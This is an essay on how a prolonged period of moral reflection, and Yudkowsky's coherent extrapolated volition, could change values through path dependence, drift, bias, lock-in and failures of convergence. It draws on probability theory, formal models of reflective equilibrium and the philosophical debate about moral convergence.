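# How prolonged moral reflection can change values: path dependence, drift and corruption

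## What prolonged reflection is and how it could go wrong

The long reflection is a proposed future period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, would work out what is valuable before making irreversible choices. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have done the most to promote the idea. MacAskill wrote *Viatopia* (2026) for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. The essay describes a stable world in which people debate the nature of the good life and what the most flourishing society would be.

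In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview about his book *The Precipice*, Ord describes the period of reflection as the second of three phases. Humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a very low level, then work out what a great future would look like, then build it. The second phase could be "as long as it needs to be". *Long reflection* (EA Forum), an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, collects guesses that range from centuries to millions of years. In an interview quoted in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (Larks, 2022), MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for ten thousand years, and added that this is next to nothing for a civilisation that might last billions of years.

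The case for waiting is that some choices, such as how to settle other star systems, may be impossible to revise, and that people have a poor record of knowing what the best society is. MacAskill points out that many of the utopias proposed since Plato's *Republic* now look like dystopias, and he expects that one designed today would look no better to our descendants.

*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post, reproduces the passages of *The Precipice* in which Ord describes the aim of the reflection as a final answer to which future is best. That may be the true answer, if moral questions have true answers. If they don't, it is "the answer we would converge to under an ideal process of reflection". If people cannot converge even then, he would settle for the best conciliation between the remaining views.

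In the interview, Arden Koehler asked whether prolonged reflection would end up looking like politics. Ord conceded that political debate today falls well short of what he wants, a consensus that people in a thousand years would still accept. Koehler also raised the worry that humanity might survive but choose wrongly. Ord does not count this as an existential catastrophe, because nothing destroys humanity's potential at any one moment. Instead, people continue down a bad path that they could leave but never do. Reflection that corrupted the participants' values would be a failure of this kind.

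Critics have mostly focused on problems other than changes in values. According to the EA Forum entry, Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson argue that making humanity safe would already require large irreversible decisions about space, world government and human enhancement, which are the decisions the reflection was supposed to prepare for. This is a serious problem for the plan to reflect before making these decisions, but it leaves open what would happen to people's values if the plan could be followed.

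### A second proposal: coherent extrapolated volition

Sixteen years before Ord's book, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what a machine far more intelligent than its makers ought to do. Like Ord, he trusted the results of extended reflection, but his proposal doesn't require anyone to do the reflecting. The machine predicts what people would want if they had reflected, and acts on the prediction.

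Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A respects his decision but frustrates what Yudkowsky calls his volition. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to all of humanity, proposing that a machine should do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together.

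The first clause covers Fred and his boxes, and the second covers better plans that he would find with more time to think. The third covers cases where Fred acts on a motive he rejects. Suppose he decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at the plan if he had less hatred in him, so the killing is not part of his volition. The last clause is needed because people form their views in company, and predicting each person's views in isolation would get them wrong. The machine then acts only where the predictions converge and the wishes of different people cohere.

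Yudkowsky thought some of these predictions would deserve less trust than others, and he named three things to measure. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as he is now. When the distance is long, the present person finds his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky proposed that a distant future self could easily veto an action but could hardly ever command one, though he partly withdrew this rule by the end of the same essay.

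A later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, addresses the problem more directly. Yudkowsky writes that not every change is an improvement, so we shouldn't ask a machine what civilisation would think in a thousand years. By then everyone might have accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. He argues that the machine needs a criterion for which changes count as progress, and suggests changes that come from learning facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better. This is sensible, but it leaves open the order in which people encounter the arguments, and whether they find an argument convincing because it is good.

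### What the reflection would be looking for

Suppose a future society, safe and in no hurry, appoints a council to decide what moral standing animals have. The answer matters because the society is about to settle other planets and must choose whether to bring farms and wild ecosystems, with the hunger, disease and predation they involve.

Whether the council could get this wrong depends on what moral claims are. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If realism is right and the suffering of hens matters, it still matters even if every councillor comes to deny it. Subjectivism is the view that what is valuable for a person depends on their attitudes, actual or idealised. If a councillor cares about hens, and would still care after any amount of thought, then the hens' welfare is valuable for her and there is no further fact she could miss.

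Most people are misinformed or confused about something, which makes their actual attitudes unreliable. Some theories therefore appeal to idealised values, the values someone would hold after reflecting under better conditions, such as with full information. For example, a councillor who approves of boiling lobsters alive only because she believes they feel nothing might oppose it after such reflection. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity.

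Philosophers call the endpoint of careful moral thinking reflective equilibrium. A person reaches it when she has adjusted her general principles and her judgments about cases until they fit together. For example, a councillor might believe that equal suffering matters equally, and also that farmers may poison rats to save grain. These beliefs are in tension, so she revises one or the other until they are consistent.

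Reflection can go wrong in different ways on the two views. For the realist, reflection is a way of discovering a truth that doesn't depend on it, so it goes wrong when it stops being reliable, and the council has no independent way to check its conclusions. For the subjectivist who appeals to idealised values, reflection determines the answer, so whether it has gone wrong depends on whether the process idealised the person or merely changed her. Enough tampering could make a councillor devoted to almost anything, and the subjectivist needs some reason to say that her new devotion doesn't show what is valuable for her.

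Many changes of mind in the council would be harmless on either view. Suppose the councillors learn that crabs feel pain and vote to protect them. They already cared about pain, so, like Fred on hearing about box B, they have changed their means after learning a fact, but not their ultimate values. A councillor's ultimate values would change, however, if she began by caring about pain wherever it occurs and ended by caring only about creatures that can plan for the future, which no discovery about crabs would require.

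The distinction is not always so clear, because people have no written list of their ultimate values to compare before and after. A councillor who starts caring about pigs after a month on a farm may have learned what pigs are like, or she may have grown fond of a few of them. An observer would struggle to tell which had happened, and she might struggle too.

### The argument

The case for worrying about prolonged reflection has four steps.

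1. Humanity should make its irreversible choices according to the values people hold after long reflection.
2. That is wise only if those values deserve authority over the choice.
3. Whether they deserve it depends on how people came to hold them.
4. Reflection can alter values by routes that the reflectors themselves would reject.

The first step is the proposal itself. The second requires only a weak assumption. Nobody would give control of the planets to a council that had deliberated for a thousand years under hypnosis, so the length of a council's deliberation cannot be the reason to listen to it.

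The third step holds even for a moral realist, who might object that a true belief is true however one comes by it. A councillor hypnotised into thinking that hens matter may be right, but the society that must act on her word has no independent access to the moral truth. It has only the council's verdict, which is good evidence only if the process behind it is reliable. For a subjectivist, the third step follows more directly, because the process is what gives the verdict its standing.

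The fourth step is largely a claim about psychology and social life, and the evidence on it is uneven. Psychologists can measure how a judgment shifts within an hour, and historians can trace how a moral outlook changes over centuries, but no one has observed a population reflecting for ten thousand years.

Even if all four steps hold, the conclusion is weaker than it may look, because present values have causes too, including upbringing, convenience and fashion. A council that refused to reflect, for fear of how reflection might change it, would be acting on values that were at least as accidental in origin as the ones reflection would produce, and less scrutinized. The origin of the values reached through reflection is so important because people would base irreversible choices on them.

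Corruption of values, then, is a change that the reflectors would reject if they saw how it came about. An obvious weakness of this working definition is that people whose values have changed thoroughly enough may look back on the process and approve of it.

### Five things that could move the council

The outcome of reflection can depend on the order in which questions are considered. A council that begins with pet dogs and moves on to pigs may extend its sympathy step by step. If it begins with mosquitoes, it may decide early that sympathy is a poor guide and never reconsider. This is path dependence, where the same starting values and evidence can lead to different endpoints because of the order of the steps or accidents along the way. Formal models can make the idea exact. Yudkowsky accepted something similar in his own proposal. He wrote that different starting definitions of volition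 might settle into different stable endpoints, each best by its own standard, and he was content as long as the result was a nice place to live. Someone who thinks that one of those endpoints is correct has more reason to worry.

Self-interest works differently, by biasing people towards conclusions that benefit them. Councillors who own cattle, for example, have a reason to conclude that cattle matter little, and they may not be aware of it. Larks fears that a long reflection would make this bias worse. If economic growth stopped, one group could gain only at another's expense, and groups would use moral arguments to advance their own interests, with their conclusions already decided. Larks admits that the proposal does not clearly call for an end to growth, and Ord expects progress in most fields to continue. But the councillors could be biased even if the economy kept growing.

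Social pressure can change the views of people who have nothing to gain. A councillor who doubts the majority view may keep quiet to stay on good terms with her colleagues, and after some years of silence she may no longer doubt it. Values can also change by chance. Over many generations, each new councillor learns the meaning of a word like "cruelty" slightly differently from the last, and the small differences add up. Gradual change like this, which no reason or purpose directs, is called value drift.

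Finally, some ideas spread more easily than others. A doctrine about animals might win over the council because it is enjoyable to believe, because it makes its holders look good, or because doubting it is seen as wicked. This is called memetic selection, after Richard Dawkins's term "meme" for a unit of culture that people copy from one another. Larks argues that war and commercial competition have so far held such ideas in check by harming groups that lose touch with reality, and that a long reflection would remove this check. The argument is stronger for engineering than for ethics, because there is little reason to expect the beliefs that help groups win wars to be the right beliefs about animals. Larks anticipates this objection and replies that practical work trains habits of careful thought that people can then apply to moral philosophy.

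These influences would mix in a real council, but it is useful to distinguish them because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, hearing the cases in a random order would expose an effect of their order but would not make the cattle owners less biased.

Living in calm conditions may itself change people's values. A commenter on Larks's post observes that people often become dedicated altruists out of a kind of desperation about the state of the world. In a world without urgent problems, fewer people would form such identities, and the reflection might arrive at different values as a result. The commenter calls this neither good nor bad. It would be hard to prevent, since the reflection can only be held in a safe world.

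### Lock-in

A later council could repair most of this damage, but only if lock-in had not already closed the question. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the standard definition. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if, before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability. The paper defines global value lock-in as a case where powerful actors might have adopted many different values beforehand, and afterwards all of them hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it.

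MacAskill quotes both definitions in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and calls them the best he knows. He finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests that nobody can leave the locked-in state, while some of the cases he cares about most involve rulers who could change course at any time but never will. A locked-in world could also keep changing, for example by cycling between boom and bust forever. Lock-in is a matter of degree because "notable" uncertainty has no sharp threshold.

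It can also happen *during* a reflection. MacAskill expects that people will one day be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences directly. A zealot might make his faith immune to evidence, and social pressure might lead ordinary people to permanently fix their abhorrence of an unpopular view. Even if nobody makes a belief permanent, people's early choices about how to edit themselves could shape what they end up believing and wanting. People may also gain the power to choose the next generation's preferences. If the first councillors used it to make their successors share their opinion of hens, the council could debate for another nine thousand years without any real chance of reaching a different answer.

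## Path dependence: when the route decides the endpoint

A council could permanently miss an answer even if nobody prevented it from reaching that answer. Its conclusion about animals might depend on which animals it happened to discuss first, and later debate might never undo the effect.

Reflection is path-dependent when two routes start from the same values and contain the same arguments and experiences, but end in different values. If one councillor has visited a slaughterhouse and another hasn't, their disagreement may only show that they have different evidence. A disagreement that comes from different starting values isn't path dependence either. The difference must also last. If the councillor who began with pet dogs and the one who began with mosquitoes argue for a century and then agree, the order affected only how they got there. Routes can differ in the order of the arguments,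 or through accidents, such as which of two equally good ways a councillor picks to resolve a conflict between her beliefs.

### A benchmark from probability theory

The order in which someone considers evidence doesn't have to affect her conclusion. A Bayesian reasoner assigns probabilities to hypotheses and, when she learns a fact, conditions on it by discarding the possibilities it rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a councillor starts with odds of 1 to 1 that crabs feel pain. She reads a study whose result is three times as likely if they do as if they don't, so her odds rise to 3 to 1. She then reads an independent study whose result is half as likely if they do, so her odds fall to 3 to 2, or a probability of 60%. If she reads the studies in the opposite order, her odds go to 1 to 2 and then to 3 to 2. She ends with the same odds because in both cases she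 keeps exactly the possibilities in which both results occurred.

This works because she learns each result for certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that leaves people unsure, and *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) illustrates it with a disease that affects 1% of people. A test is positive for 90% of those who have the disease and 5% of those who don't. A clear positive means about a 15% chance of disease, and a clear negative about 0.1%. If a doctor reads the result in the dark and is 80% sure that it is positive, Jeffrey's rule averages these two chances, with weights of 80% and 20%, and gives about a 12% chance of disease.

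If the doctor looks again in equally bad light and is now only 30% sure, Jeffrey's rule averages again with the new weights and gives about 5%. If she had taken the same two looks in the opposite order, she would have finished at 12%. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) gives a similar example, in which two uncertain pieces of evidence about one variable contradict each other, and credits Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell with the general result.

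The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a different rule, which treats the glimpse in the dark as evidence of a fixed strength. Under this rule, the doctor arrives at a chance of 3% instead of 12%, and as Jacobs notes, repeated updates give the same result in any order. Pearl's rule uses only the strength of the evidence, while Jeffrey's uses the doctor's new level of confidence, which already mixes the evidence with what she believed before.

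Marc Lange argued in 2000 that the effect of order is not a defect in Jeffrey's rule, and Cassell (2019) revisits his defence in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*. Reversing the updates does not reverse the experiences behind them. Before looking, the doctor gives a positive result a probability of only 6%, so a glimpse has to multiply the odds by about 64 to make her 80% sure. If she is already at 30%, it only has to multiply them by about 9. A doctor who goes to 80% and then 30% has therefore seen different things from one who goes to 30% and then 80%.

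Moral reflection is closer to Jeffrey's rule than to Pearl's, because what a person takes from an argument depends on what she has already concluded. Suppose a councillor first accepts an argument that sympathy for animals is a by-product of the instinct to care for babies. When she later visits a slaughterhouse, she attributes her distress to that instinct and gives it little weight. Her colleague visits the slaughterhouse first and treats his distress as the best evidence he has. When he later hears the argument about instinct, he finds it clever but unconvincing. Lange's defence does not help here because, unlike the doctors, the councillors saw the same things.

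A sufficiently ideal reasoner could avoid this dependence on order. If a councillor had settled in advance how much every possible argument should count in light of every other, she could hear them in any order and reach the same conclusion, but no human has such a plan. Jacobs suggests that sensitivity to order may make Jeffrey's rule the better model of human thought. People who read that Alice is pregnant and then that Bob visits her picture something different from people who read the same two sentences in the opposite order. Psychologists have also found order effects in moral judgments.

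### The Pólya urn

Early accidents could still affect where moral reflection ends up after thousands of years. The mathematician George Pólya studied a simple process in which the effects of early accidents don't fade.

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. Two reds in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues have the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After *n* draws, every number of red draws from 0 to *n* has the same probability, 1/(*n* + 1). After a thousand draws, an urn that is at least 90% red is about as likely as one that is between 45% and 55% red.

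In any single run, the share of red settles to a limit. Over many runs, these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the early draws have the most influence on where a run ends up. The first draw raises the share of its colour from 50% to 67%, while the hundredth raises it by less than one percentage point because the urn already holds 101 balls. If the first three draws are all red, which happens in a quarter of runs, the final share of red averages 80%. With a fair coin, by contrast, the share of heads tends to a half however the first three tosses fall.

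To apply this to the council, suppose it hears a thousand ambiguous cases about animals, the same ones in every run. It decides each case for the animal (red) or against it (blue), and it follows precedent, so the probability of a red decision equals red's share of past decisions. One run may end with a council that nearly always sides with the animals, and another with a council that almost never does. In both runs, the councillors would see their view become steadier as they heard more cases, and they could easily mistake this for a sign of getting closer to the truth.

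Real councillors also respond to the merits of a case. Suppose that one decision in ten follows the merits, which favour the animal 70% of the time, and the other nine follow precedent. The share of decisions favouring the animal then approaches 70% in every run, whatever the first decisions were. Long reflection therefore eventually corrects early accidents, but extremely slowly. Halving the average gap left by an early accident takes about a thousand times as many cases as the council has heard so far, or about four times as many if half of its decisions follow the merits. How long a reflection must last depends heavily on how much the reflectors defer to their own past conclusions.

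### Full information and its critics

Some philosophers hoped to avoid path dependence by looking only at the end of the process. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed full-information accounts, on which what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant. All routes to full information end with the same knowledge, so the route wouldn't matter if that knowledge settled what people want.

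In 1988 David Velleman objected that a person can represent the same fact in many ways, and that how she represents it affects what she wants. A councillor could learn how a hen lives from a table of injuries or from a film, and the film would probably move her more. There is no neutral way to present all the facts, so there is no single answer to what she would want once she had them.

David Sobel's 1994 objection is that a fully informed person would struggle to compare all the lives open to her, because she would need to know each from the inside. If she lived them one after another, her memories of the earlier lives would change how she experienced the later ones. Someone who has lived a hundred other lives cannot experience life in a closed religious community as its members do, because part of their experience is not knowing the alternatives. She might instead forget each life before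 she began the next and recover all the memories at the end, but there is little reason to trust the preferences of a person who has just remembered a hundred lives at once.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what a life is like depends on the character of the person who lives it, and nobody can have every character. A being who could take up the points of view of all these characters would be so unlike the original person that it is unclear why its preferences should determine what is good for her.

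The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised the problem of order in a 2021 essay on idealised values. He points out that values often form by accident in ordinary life. Someone who meets a young doctor who likes Stoic philosophy may follow her to Delaware for her training, start reading Seneca and make new friends. He suspects that chance would still play some part in better conditions. A person who eventually learned every fact, read every novel and had every experience might end up with different values if she did so in a different order. Asking what a fully informed version of her would want doesn't help if equally qualified versions want different things.

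Carlsmith adds that full information leaves many decisions open. For example, someone seeking reflective equilibrium has to decide how much a theory's simplicity should count against an intuition that conflicts with the theory, and if subjectivism is true, no further fact about the world could settle this.

Telling her to use whichever procedure she endorses may not help, because she may be torn about procedures too. Carlsmith compares this advice to telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to settle the matter by a vote, using the best system. He imagines Bob, who wants to set up a "moral parliament" in which delegates represent his conflicting values. The design Bob chooses might depend on the weather, his breakfast or the books he read last, and his view of which design best represents him might depend on his breakfast too. The council has the same difficulty. It has to choose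 a voting rule before it can vote on hens, and that choice may be just as accidental.

These are arguments that path dependence is possible, and Carlsmith describes his own that way. They don't indicate how common it is.

### Computer models of reflective equilibrium

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the search for reflective equilibrium into a procedure that a computer can run. An agent in their model chooses from a fixed pool of sentences, some of which imply others. Her commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a set of principles from the same pool. Three measures score her position:

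- *Account* is how closely her commitments match what her theory implies.
- *Systematicity* is how much her theory implies with how few principles.
- *Faithfulness* is how far she has kept the commitments she began with.

The total score is a weighted average of these. The agent picks the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given the theory, and repeats until neither changes. Her score never falls, and the process always stops.

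*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) describes an agent who believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, and that nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone fits her judgments about the judge and the bridge, but it forbids diverting the trolley. When account is weighted at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10, she adopts the principle and gives up her judgment about the bystander.

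Sometimes two revisions are equally good. In one example from Beisbart and colleagues, an agent starts with five judgments, A to E. Principle P implies A, B and C but contradicts D. Principle Q implies C, D and E but contradicts B. The principles exclude each other and fit the agent's judgments equally well, so the program chooses between them at random. If it chooses Q, the agent first keeps A as an extra principle, then drops it because the theory is simpler without it. She ends up denying B, which she believed at the start, and having no view on A. If it chooses P, she keeps A and B, denies D and has no view on E. Both endpoints get the highest possible score.

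Freivogel measured how often this happens by generating 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven sentences and their negations, with two random starting positions for each. About half of the 26,000 starts led to a full equilibrium, where the score is as high as possible and the theory matches the commitments exactly. Of these, 23% could reach more than one such endpoint from the same starting commitments and with the same weights.

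Agents with different starting points agreed less. Among the pairs in which each agent had a single endpoint, 27% reached the same one. Because their starting values differed, the remaining disagreement is not path dependence, but the figure shows how far the procedure can overcome such differences. Freivogel also counted the pairs with compatible positions, meaning that the two agents could pool their commitments without contradiction. The share rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after. However, 17% of the pairs that began with compatible positions ended with incompatible ones.

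In another test he ran every possible starting position through 30 sets of relations. In a typical set, 870 starting positions reached a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria between them. So not every starting position can survive reflection. But for every sentence in every set, some endpoint included the sentence and some endpoint included its negation, so a council could not count on reflection alone to rule out any particular claim about hens.

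Freivogel credits the agreement mainly to systematicity, because few theories imply a lot with few principles. His additional runs support this only in part. With faithfulness fixed at 0.10, raising the weight on systematicity from 0.35 to 0.55 increased the share of compatible endpoints from 31% to 57%, but more of the pairs in that run were also compatible at the start. Lowering the weight to 0.20 left the share at 31%. If he is right, the agreement comes from a shared preference for simple theories, and Carlsmith asks why simplicity should count in ethics at all if there is no moral truth for simple theories to track.

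The 23% figure probably understates the problem. Agents in this model survey all the sentences at once instead of meeting cases in sequence, so ties are the only source of path dependence. Freivogel also expects more ties in realistic examples, which may involve more than a hundred sentences.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models agents who meet cases one at a time. Each case is a list of features that are present or absent. An agent's rule consists of a typical case and a tolerance, which is the number of features in which another case may differ from it and still qualify. Suppose a councillor is deciding which animals to protect, based on whether they feel pain, remember, recognise their companions and plan ahead. Her typical protected animal does everything except plan, and her tolerance is one. She then meets a creature that does everything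 except feel pain. Her intuition is to protect it, but her rule excludes it because it differs from her typical animal in both pain and planning.

She can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, relax her tolerance or change her typical animal. If she changes the animal, she could choose one with all four abilities or one that only remembers and recognises its companions. Either would bring the new creature in, but the choice affects later cases. An animal that feels pain, remembers and plans, but does not recognise its companions, qualifies with the first choice but not the second. Once she has decided a case, she may not change her rule in a way that overturns the decision.

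Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran groups of ten agents who did not communicate. When the agents began with different rules, they usually reached close to ten different equilibria. They agreed much more when they shared a starting rule, a way of handling conflicts, a ranking of the features and the order of the cases. Even then they could diverge, because there was a small element of chance in how they resolved conflicts. Giving them the cases in different orders made them diverge more. So did giving them more intuitions, since they could diverge each time an intuition clashed with a rule.

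Baumgaertner and Lassiter banned overturning old decisions to guarantee that every agent reaches an equilibrium. They argue that if agents fail to agree under such favourable conditions, real people will not do better. This argument is less convincing for agreement between agents than for each agent's success in reaching an equilibrium, because the ban gives early decisions permanent force, as in the urn. People can reopen cases, and a council that regularly did so might depend less on its agenda than the simulated agents do.

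Communication might also help the agents agree. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes a later model by Baumgaertner and Lassiter in which agents tell one another how they have classified each case. The more connections the agents have, the more likely they are to settle on the same principle. But they treat each other's decisions as precedents, so those who decide early may influence everyone else. Communication could then produce agreement while leaving the choice of principle to chance.

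Another proposal, from the philosopher Folke Tersman, is that people should set aside any judgment that equally competent people dispute. Brun and colleagues report that he accepts a drawback, which is that with fewer judgments to go on, more theories will fit them equally well.

### When several endpoints do no harm

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that reaching reflective equilibrium is not enough to justify a moral view. Someone who starts out convinced that people should occasionally kill at random could follow the method perfectly and keep that conviction. They also take seriously the idea that a good method should lead careful inquirers to converge, and point out that reflective equilibrium doesn't ensure this. Their argument is mainly about people with different starting points. Path dependence makes the problem worse, because even one person with a single starting point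 may be able to justify a claim or its opposite, depending on how a tie happens to break.

Freivogel replies that more than one position can be justified. Yudkowsky takes a similar view and is willing to accept any of several stable endpoints. Freivogel's reply has some force, since two good doctors may recommend different treatments and nobody concludes that medicine is worthless.

Whether moral reflection can have several acceptable endpoints depends partly on whether moral realism is true. If there is a true answer to the moral question about hens, two endpoints that contradict each other on it cannot both be right. A realist can accept several endpoints only if they differ because one leaves open a question that another answers, or if the realist treats their disagreement as a sign of how uncertain to be.

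A subjectivist has more ways to respond. Carlsmith suggests that people could tolerate a good deal of indeterminacy, just as they accept that some men are bald without knowing exactly how much hair a bald man can have. His possible idealised selves may disagree about a lot, but he expects hardly any of them to want to torture cats, so torturing cats would still be a mistake for him. Similarly, in the example with principles P and Q, both endpoints include judgment C, so the tie doesn't matter to a council that has to act only on C.

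The council does have something to fear if it must act on B, which one endpoint affirms and the other denies. The subjectivist may reply that nothing is lost either way, since neither endpoint is the correct one. That is plausible for a councillor who began with no firm view about B, but a reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that people with firm convictions may give up something they care about deeply for the sake of a partly arbitrary procedure. Reversibility also matters. A council that picks one of two acceptable farming laws can change it later, but not once it has filled other planets with farms.

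The reply also assumes that the route is accidental. If the order of the agenda determines the endpoint, whoever sets the agenda can choose it. A chair who owns cattle could put the mosquitoes first, and the councillors might then reason their way to the conclusion he wants without making a mistake.

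## Would careful reflectors converge anyway?

If careful reflectors reached the same values by every route, the chair who put the mosquitoes first could delay the council's verdict on hens but couldn't change it.

### The case for convergence

The philosopher Michael Smith gave an influential argument for expecting agreement in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his view, what a person has reason to do depends on what a fully rational version of her would want her to do. As Hubin explains in *Converging on values* (1999), Smith was trying to reconcile the belief that moral claims are objective with the belief that they motivate people. These beliefs seem to conflict because motivation comes from desires, and people's desires differ. If everyone would have the same desires once they were fully rational, moral claims could be both objective and motivating.

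Smith also thought there was evidence that this would happen, and Hassan sets out that evidence in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*. People already agree about a lot. Disagreements over slavery, workers' rights and democracy once looked permanent, and moral argument helped to end them. Where people still disagree, it is often because of ignorance or bad reasoning, which fully rational people would be free of. Smith concluded that the best explanation of the trend is that people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious. Michael Huemer made a similar argument in 2016, pointing out that opinion on war, torture, slavery and women's suffrage has moved in a liberal direction in almost every country.

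The case for convergence has four premises: moral agreement has grown, argument produced much of it, the arguments worked because they were good, and people who reflected for much longer would continue to converge.

Smith no longer accepts all of the theory behind this. In the abstract of *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024), he says his earlier book was wrong about what makes a desire held for its own sake open to criticism. He now looks for the answer in what it is to be an agent. In other work he has argued that any ideal agent would want to help others exercise their capacities to learn about the world and achieve their aims, and would not want to interfere. If he is right, all reflectors would share those desires, but the council would still have to decide whether a hen has aims in the relevant sense.

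Two critics argue that Smith's view requires more agreement than he can expect. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, finds no adequate justification for claiming that reasons require convergence or that it will occur. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* points out that Smith needs unanimous agreement, so a single clear-headed criminal who still wanted to rob people would refute him. Lenman, in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, argues that people can be morally committed without expecting every rational agent to agree. A long reflection could likewise work without unanimity, since a council could act on a verdict that a few criminals reject.

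### Did people agree for good reasons?

There is even some doubt that agreement has grown. A footnote in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, cites a survey analysis finding that Western countries and the rest of the world have moved apart on some questions. The record is especially poor on the council's question. Animal rights movements have gained support, but factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, now kill more than 70 billion land animals a year.

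Where agreement has grown, it may not have come from good arguments. Hassan notes that skilled speakers can persuade people with bad arguments and that people concede more to speakers they find attractive. In one experiment, young Chinese men were more willing to accept an unfair offer from an attractive woman. Some people give in because they are afraid to be in the minority. In colonised countries, people have had to argue their case within institutions their rulers controlled.

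Agreement also spreads without any argument. From the seventh century, non-Muslims in Islamic states paid a tax called the jizya in return for legal protection, which gave them a financial reason to convert. Hassan suggests that later generations came to hold the new values sincerely. Scandinavian nobles' reasons for becoming Christian included the wealth of the Christians they met and the Danes' need to stay independent of the Germans. Sometimes people care more about agreeing than about what they agree on, just as a football team needs matching shirts but can choose almost any colour.

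Moorhouse and MacAskill give a clearer example in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, said he had received a revelation that the Church should prohibit polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval may be sincere, but it is poor evidence of what Mormons would have concluded if they had reflected without government pressure.

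Defenders of Smith can reply that local stories like this one don't explain why conquest, conformity and trade would have pushed so many societies in the same direction. Hassan answers that a common cause need not be a moral truth. Shaun Nichols, for example, argues that norms survive better when they fit human emotions. Nietzsche thought that equality appealed to the weak because it protected them from the strong, and since every hierarchy contains weak people, the value could spread from one society to another. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that industrial economies may reward liberal values. If so, the trend might not survive if machines did all the work.

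Hassan holds that if such explanations are even possible, we can't infer moral realism from agreement. That seems right, but it doesn't show that moral argument had little effect. British pressure explains why other countries gave up the slave trade, but not why Britain had turned against it. Nichols's explanation is even somewhat reassuring for a subjectivist, because if all humans share emotions that favour certain norms, separate councils might settle on the same norms without any moral truth to guide them.

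People today are also badly placed to judge whether the trend has been progress, because it formed the values they judge it by. *Convergence and Compromise* illustrates this with Douglas Hofstadter's image of someone on a beach at sunset who feels lucky to be standing where a line of light on the water points straight at him, although everyone else on the beach also sees a line pointing at them.

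Even if the trend was progress driven by argument, it might not extend to the hens. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that much past progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Hens and people who don't yet exist cannot do this, and future digital minds might not either, if their makers designed them never to complain.

### A basin of attraction

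One reason to hope for convergence does not depend on history. People might correct their errors as they reflect, so that those who began with somewhat distorted values would still end up in the right place. Similarly, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the same point at the bottom. Mathematicians call the set of starting points that lead to such an end point its basin of attraction.

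In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI, asks whether human values have such a basin, meaning a wide range of starting points that lead to the same values. He was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had argued that an AI could safely start with a slightly wrong picture of what its overseer wants. As long as the AI knew that the overseer would prefer a better picture, it would try to improve the one it had. Dai noticed that the overseer may also be wrong about their own values. If people can make that mistake, they must be on course to correct it themselves, because an AI that only improves its picture of what they want now would not fix it.

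He gives several reasons to worry that they aren't. People may give too much weight to the religion or ideology of their time. They may have little interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, admire certainty more than doubt, and choose advisers who agree with them. They may also make innocent mistakes in unfamiliar situations, for example about which changes to their own minds are safe.

Habits for handling disagreement are probably the most important of these. A councillor who cares too little about hens but enjoys hearing objections has some chance of correcting her view. Her colleague may be right about hens, but if he avoids objections, he will probably keep any errors he makes about fish.

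A commenter on Dai's post guessed that the basin is broad if people are careful enough. They would look for mistakes using their current best idea of what a mistake is, and could remove errors faster than they added them. The commenter added that the basin might be wide in some directions and very thin in others. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful, since by his generous estimate only about three people were working full-time on the relevant questions.

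Another commenter asked whether the basin contains only one stable point. Over several generations, an AI would shape the society in which people grow up, and those people would then correct the AI. The commenter thought it would be astonishing if such a complex feedback process had only one stable point.

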